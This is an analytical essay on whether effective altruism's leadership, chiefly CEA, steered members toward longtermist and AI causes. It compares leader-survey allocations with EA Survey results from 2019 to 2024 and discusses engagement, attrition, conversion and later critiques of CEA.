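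Gertler also corrected his description of the meeting's purpose. He had said it was about building the movement, but Labenz, who ran the Forum, had meant something broader in an internal document. CEA wanted people who worked out what the movement should prioritise, whether that was growth or something else. The critic found this sensible but objected that a list of people who shape the movement's direction depends much more on the judgement and acquaintances of whoever draws it up than a list of organisations that recruit new members, which anyone could compile.

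Even if all 23 people who didn't answer had wanted only 20% for the long-term future, the average for the whole list would have been about 40%, which puts a rough limit on how much the missing replies matter. We can't set such a limit for the people CEA never invited, and most of the critics' argument was about them.

### Dalton's concession and what followed

At the end of 2019, Max Dalton, who had been CEA's interim director at the time of the Forum and was now its executive director, joined the discussion and described how CEA had chosen the guests. Labenz drew up a long list, with suggestions from some outside advisers. She, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise voted yes, no or maybe on each person, and Labenz made the final decision. Dalton expected the result to be "somewhat biased by our networks" and by what the three of them assumed about people and organisations. He thought readers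 should see the guests as some people whom CEA staff thought it useful to bring together, not as a definitive list of leaders.

Dalton thought the name "EA Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake, though some of his colleagues thought changing it would cause confusion. He also criticized how CEA had presented the results. CEA warned readers in the text not to take them as the movement's consensus, but the title encouraged people to move their own views towards those of "EA leaders".

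He then went further than the critics had asked, writing that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways" and that people could reasonably be suspicious of how it set priorities between causes. His example was the handbook that Savoie had criticised. Dalton had published it without consulting enough researchers who weren't longtermists, and it had appeared to represent effective altruism without doing so accurately. CEA gave this book to newcomers, so the admission provides evidence about the charge of steering that the leaders' answers can't.

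Dalton promised that CEA would think more carefully about whom it invited and what the event was for, and that he would write more about its approach to causes. He also wanted CEA to become more agnostic, by finding methods nobody could manipulate for deciding how much to talk about each cause. For example, it might pay an independent contractor to identify people who had spent more than two years comparing causes full-time, and survey them. CEA would then no longer choose the respondents, but they would probably still favour the long-term future. When 80,000 Hours looked at researchers of that kind separately in 2017, they favoured it even more strongly than the other leaders did.

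CEA dropped the name in 2020, but the renamed event had a narrower focus and a greater concentration of staff from longtermist organisations, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of that year's unpublished survey. Respondents gave 28% to AI, about 50% to the long-term future as a whole and 23% to meta work. The categories had changed, so small differences from 2019 mean little, but the more longtermist guest list evidently didn't make the answers much more longtermist.

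CEA later acknowledged on its public mistakes page that it had invited a disproportionate number of people from longtermist organisations, and that it should have stopped using the old name once the guests no longer represented the movement's leaders. CEA also conceded that it had presented some projects as broadly EA when they overrepresented causes it favoured.

CEA's record on published material was less consistent. In 2018 Dalton had announced extra articles to balance the second edition of the handbook, but they apparently never appeared. One critic judged that the third edition still favoured longtermism, though less than the second. CEA also ran effectivealtruism.org, the first site that many newcomers find. The reading list on the site's homepage covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty from late 2017 until March 2021, when a member complained to CEA. This was more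 than a year after Dalton's concession.

Dalton eventually answered the question that Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe had left open. He wrote in later comment threads that CEA preferred to promote principles over causes, but that where it had to divide content between causes, as in the handbook or at EA Global, it should represent the range of expert views. He guessed that this meant 70% to 80% for longtermist work and other work on extinction risks, and later lowered the figure to about 60%. His first guess was close to the leaders' 2019 division, which gives 70% to the long-term future if meta work is excluded. He added that CEA still lacked very good data on expert opinion, which suggests that nobody had carried out the independent survey. CEA's strategy page at the time would probably have given readers a different idea of its approach, and Dalton's fuller statement of the policy was still an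 unpublished draft in September 2022.

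## Since 2020: leaders against members, or engaged against less engaged members

In May 2020 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and led it at the time, argued that critics of the leader surveys had been wrong to compare leaders with everyone who took the EA Survey, from people who run local groups to people who have read a few articles. The 2019 EA Survey was the first to ask respondents how engaged they were, so Todd could compare the leaders with committed members only. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, he concluded that the leaders and these core members mostly agreed, and that the main disagreement was between the core and newer or less involved members.

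### Todd's reanalysis

Even among members as a whole, answers in 2019 depended heavily on the question. Rethink Priorities found that global poverty got the most "top priority" ratings, ahead of climate change and AI, when members could give that rating to as many causes as they liked. But when they had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose poverty or any other area.

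Todd started with the roughly 450 of 2,100 respondents who had put themselves at level 5, the top of the engagement scale. He estimated that the movement had around 1,000 people this engaged. He compared the level 5 respondents' top causes with the leaders' average division of resources from 2019, then repeated the comparison with level 4 included.

| Group | Long-term future | Meta work | Near-term causes |
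|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders: ideal division of resources | 54% | 20% | 24% |
| Members at level 5: top cause | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Members at levels 4 and 5: top cause | 43% | 24% | 33% |

(The 24% for meta work in the last row is what the other two figures leave.)

Todd called the differences in the last row "fairly modest", but they look bigger if we separate the two levels. Each level made up about half of the roughly 900 people in that row, so the level 4 members must have split about 38% for the long-term future and 42% for near-term causes. Level 4 members were still fairly involved in the community, as the survey's examples of level 4 activities were attending EA Global, applying for career coaching and organising a meetup. Todd wrote that the leaders represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people pretty well, but his figures only really support this for the first thousand.

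Among members at engagement level 3, the two most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Some of the contrast with the core arises because Todd's categories counted climate change as a near-term cause. Rethink Priorities found that 46% of the members who rated climate change a top priority chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area.

Todd saw that his argument might be circular. The definition of level 5 mentions leading a group or working at an EA organisation, which may be harder for people who aren't already longtermists. He therefore looked at members of the EA Forum, whom Savoie had suggested as a fair sample, and at people who worked at EA organisations. Both groups gave similar results. People who had been involved for longer also leaned towards longtermist causes. Level 5 members' current work roughly matched the leaders' ideal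 division too, though fewer worked on AI than the leaders wanted. These checks are less independent than they look, since many of the same people would appear in every group.

A more serious problem is that the leaders divided up resources while the members named a top cause. If most leaders gave the long-term future a share close to the 54% average, perhaps 80% or 90% of them would have named it as their top cause, far more than the 48% of members at level 5 who did. Nobody asked the leaders for their top cause in 2019, so we can't check.

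Todd acknowledged the mismatch but still thought the similarity of the figures was notable. He also said some leaders might have given the division they thought would represent the community, rather than the one they preferred. If many did, that would partly explain why the leaders' answers resembled members' views.

### Persuasion or departure

Denise Melchin objected in the comments that engagement might depend on agreeing with longtermism. She expected non-longtermists to report being less engaged, or to stop identifying with the movement, even if their donations and career plans hadn't changed.

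Suppose a movement has 100 members, of whom 40 are longtermists. If 30 of the other 60 leave, longtermists make up 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, although nobody has changed their mind. The share would also be 57% if nobody left and 17 of the 60 became longtermists. A survey of current priorities alone would give the same result in both cases.

Todd agreed that departures might be a factor. He thought the problem would then be that people were leaving over the core's unusual causes, and the leaders would still represent the core that remained. This is a fair answer to his own question, but it doesn't address whether the leaders had steered the community. Another commenter pointed out that if they had changed its priorities, the resulting agreement was a cause for remorse rather than celebration. Todd conceded in a footnote that leaders' past priorities might have produced the agreement,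 but he thought decisions should rest on the community as it existed in 2020.

He also suggested that it would be reasonable to design infrastructure such as EA Global around the core's priorities. That could make the agreement reinforce itself, because a conference built around the core's causes will appeal most to people who share them, and attending it counts towards level 4.

The best evidence for persuasion is that many members said they had changed cause. Of the 1,944 people who answered a question about this in 2019, 42% prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Rethink Priorities reports that 57% of those who switched had originally prioritised global poverty, and that a little over half of all switchers now chose the long-term future as their broad area.

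The 57% is less striking than it sounds, because many people started with poverty. More usefully, 55% of the members who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining. Since 41% of members chose it, roughly 22% of respondents were longtermists who had switched. Some may only have moved from one longtermist cause to another, but departures alone clearly don't explain the longtermists' share.

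People can also switch without being convinced. One commenter on Todd's post said they might look like a convert from the outside, but were agnostic about longtermism and had put the community's preferences above their own. The commenter also thought others might have felt they had to appear longtermist to keep access to the community. The survey would count all these people as having changed cause.

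Career advice may also have played a part. Members who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future than otherwise similar members (95% confidence interval: 7 to 23 points). But 80,000 Hours chose whom to coach, and people who already liked its priorities had more reason to apply, so we can't infer how many members changed their views because of the coaching.

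David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied to Melchin's objection with data going back to 2017. Among all respondents, support for longtermist causes had grown and support for poverty had fallen, though poverty still had over 50% more support than AI. EA Forum members, about a fifth of the sample, had changed less and were closer to the leaders throughout. Moss thought Forum membership was a better measure than self-rated engagement, because the Forum covered a wider range of causes than EA Global or jobs at EA organisations. He accepted that people who weren't longtermists might have been dropping out since before 2017, which his data couldn't show.

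The evidence on why people leave is patchy. In the 2019 survey, people whose interest in the movement had fallen over the past year most often blamed being too busy (18%), followed by a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's (12%). *Retention in EA* draws on conversations with about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups outside universities, who said people left because they couldn't find a way to contribute, didn't fit the culture or fell out with someone, went through a big life change, or burned out. Disagreement about causes could explain some of the first two reasons, although it wasn't listed separately. For example, someone who wants to work on global health will find it harder to contribute if most of the openings are in AI.

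In later data from Moss, 22% of the members who were dissatisfied with the movement mentioned how it prioritised causes, and 16% mentioned its focus on AI, extinction risks or longtermism. The second group mostly falls within the first, so the percentages can't be added. More importantly, these people had stayed in the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Help needed surveying non EAs* calls the available information about people who don't engage "limited and skewed" for this reason, and asks readers to refer acquaintances who had left or had never got involved. There is good evidence that many members switched to longtermist causes, but for now there is no good estimate of how many others left over them.

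### Asking both groups the same question

By 2023, members had started to be asked the same question as leaders about what share of resources each cause should get. About 600 members were asked it in a supplement to the EA Survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report average shares of 29.7% for global health and development, 23.2% for AI, 18.7% for farmed animals, 16% for other extinction risks and 5.1% for wild animals.

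They compared these figures with the leaders' answers from 2019, but an August 2023 survey by the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum is closer in time. Of the 45 people surveyed, 41 answered a similar question, and they gave AI 47%. In 2024 the EA Survey and the Forum's survey used the same three broad categories, so that year offers the cleanest comparison available.

| Group | Long-term future | Near-term, people | Near-term, animals |
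|---|---|---|---|
| Forum invitees, August 2023 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Members, winter 2023–24 | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Forum attendees, 2024 | 45% | 23% | 24% |
| Members, 2024 | 35% | 37% | 24% |
| Members at levels 4 and 5, 2024 | 39% | 30% | not given |
| Members at levels 1 to 3, 2024 | 30% | 46% | not given |

In 2023, the invitees wanted about twice as much devoted to the long-term future as members did, and about twice as much to AI. Engagement explains little of this gap, since Elsey and Moss found that highly engaged members' answers didn't differ dramatically from other members'. This is hard to reconcile with Todd's view that leaders and core members agree. The wording of the Forum's question may have widened the gap somewhat. It asked what the movement's work should be "in service of", so an invitee could have counted community building as AI work if its purpose was to recruit AI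 researchers.

The 2024 figures fit Todd's view much better. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found that highly engaged members gave the long-term future 9 points more than less engaged members did, and near-term work for people 16 points less. The Forum's attendees differed from highly engaged members by only about 6 and 7 points on the same two causes. The members' averages add up to about 106%, so small differences mean little. Even so, the two groups of members differed more from each other than attendees did from highly engaged members.

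The Forum's average for the long-term future fell by 29 points in about a year. A change of guests seems a more likely cause than leaders changing their minds on this scale. CEA had picked the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, and only 25 people answered. Agreement that the movement should promote AI safety ideas more than its other ideas also dropped by over a point on a seven-point scale, and Rethink Priorities warned that this might reflect who had been invited. If the guest list can change the average this much, we can't use one year's survey to measure how far leaders in general differ from members.

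Individual answers in 2024 also varied widely around the average. Attendees gave the long-term future from about 25% to 80%, and AI from about 5% to 45%. They had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time. Compared with the leaders of 2019, they gave a similar share to AI on average, but about one and a half times as much to global health and farmed animals.

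A commenter named Grayden pointed out that the engagement scale gives more weight to working directly for the movement than to donating or having a career elsewhere, so people who care about global health may rate themselves as less engaged even when they are just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but noted that members who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away a tenth of their income also favoured longtermist causes more than other members did. This is a useful check because people can take the pledge without working in the movement.

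### How members' support for AI grew

Members have moved a long way towards AI. In 2024, 35% of them rated it a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, and the average ratings of the two causes were level. The two causes were already close in 2022.

Part of the rise in support for AI work comes from a change in who answers the survey. Highly engaged people, who favor AI work more, grew from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But Elsey and Moss found that support also rose among less engaged members, so the change in respondents can't explain the whole rise.

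Members' ratings of AI have risen since 2022, but their agreement with longtermism has not, so growing belief in longtermism does not explain the rise either. In 2022, 46% of members agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Some members may have come to think that AI could do great harm within their own lifetimes. Rapid progress in AI would be an obvious reason, and it would have affected leaders and members alike without anyone steering them.

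Moss did think leaders had influence. A commenter had pointed out that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the money for meta work, with most of it going towards longtermism, and argued that the survey results should be adjusted for this. Moss replied that the effect of funding was unclear. He guessed that much of the shift from near-term to longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's elites, which was partly separate from their money. Moss has analysed the EA Survey for years, and his guess is close to what critics had been saying.

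CEA's staff had fairly broad views. *What do staff at CEA believe?* (Lizka, 2023) describes an anonymous poll from April 2023, which 31 of about 40 staff answered. Asked which causes should be key priorities for the movement, 26 of 30 ticked AI, 25 biosecurity, 22 farmed animals and 21 global health. Only two people ticked only longtermist causes. But staff could tick any number of causes, and the median person ticked five, so someone who thought AI ten times as important as global health might well have ticked both. In a separate question, 13 staff agreed that AI was the biggest issue facing humanity.

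Lizka put the poll together quickly and hadn't planned to publish it. She asked whether staff thought colleagues would stigmatise them for their opinions on causes, and seven leaned towards yes. She found no pattern in the causes those seven favoured.

### Criticism of CEA after 2020

Two long critiques of CEA, from 2022 and 2026, argue mainly from how it ran its programmes and not from what leaders told surveys.

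An anonymous member wrote the first for a contest that invited criticism of the movement. It goes through CEA's community projects one by one, and most of its complaints are about missed commitments, unpublished evaluations and mistakes that CEA understated. The critic also argued that CEA had used shared resources such as effectivealtruism.org to favour the causes its leadership supported over those the wider community supported, and called this the most significant ongoing mistake. The critic also asked whether the community should have a seat on CEA's board. CEA later published a page explaining how it chose and moderated content, which partly answered the complaint about causes because readers could now judge CEA against a stated policy.

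In 2025 CEA described its strategy as "principles-first" stewardship, meaning that it would organise the community around principles such as impartiality and openness to evidence, while aiming for growth. As stated, the strategy answers the old charge that CEA was promoting AI as a cause in the movement's name.

The second critique, from May 2026, was by a former CEA employee who managed its grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. The critic liked the strategy in principle but thought CEA's methods of growth undermined it. CEA had judged the grants mainly by case studies of group members who went on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers often gave members career advice, and their future funding depended on producing such cases, so they had a reason to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise as impactful, whether or not those careers suited them. CEA could steer people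 in this way without telling anyone which cause to support.

This is first-hand testimony about an incentive, so it is more useful for learning about steering than another opinion survey would be. The critic admitted that it was hard to tell what effect the incentive had. The wider claim, that experienced members have drifted away because the community no longer suits them, is based mostly on the critic's acquaintances. The critic also credited CEA with some efforts in the other direction, including the criticism contest and a commitment to welcome people who favour different causes.

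Many members seem to think the movement has too little leadership. In early 2024, according to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 41% agreed that effective altruism had a vacuum of leadership and 22% disagreed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed a little over a year earlier. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had slipped slightly further since a survey just after the collapse. Members can see a vacuum of leadership and still object to being steered, if they want leaders who explain their decisions and answer for them.

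The organisers of the 2023 Forum came closer to asking directly about steering than those of any earlier leader survey. In an anonymous questionnaire, they asked invitees how much their organisation ended up deferring to others on its priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). On average, respondents reported deferring much more to Open Philanthropy (4.4) than to CEA (2.1). Only 23 of the 45 invitees answered, and an organisation may defer to a funder just because it has to plan around what the funder will pay for.
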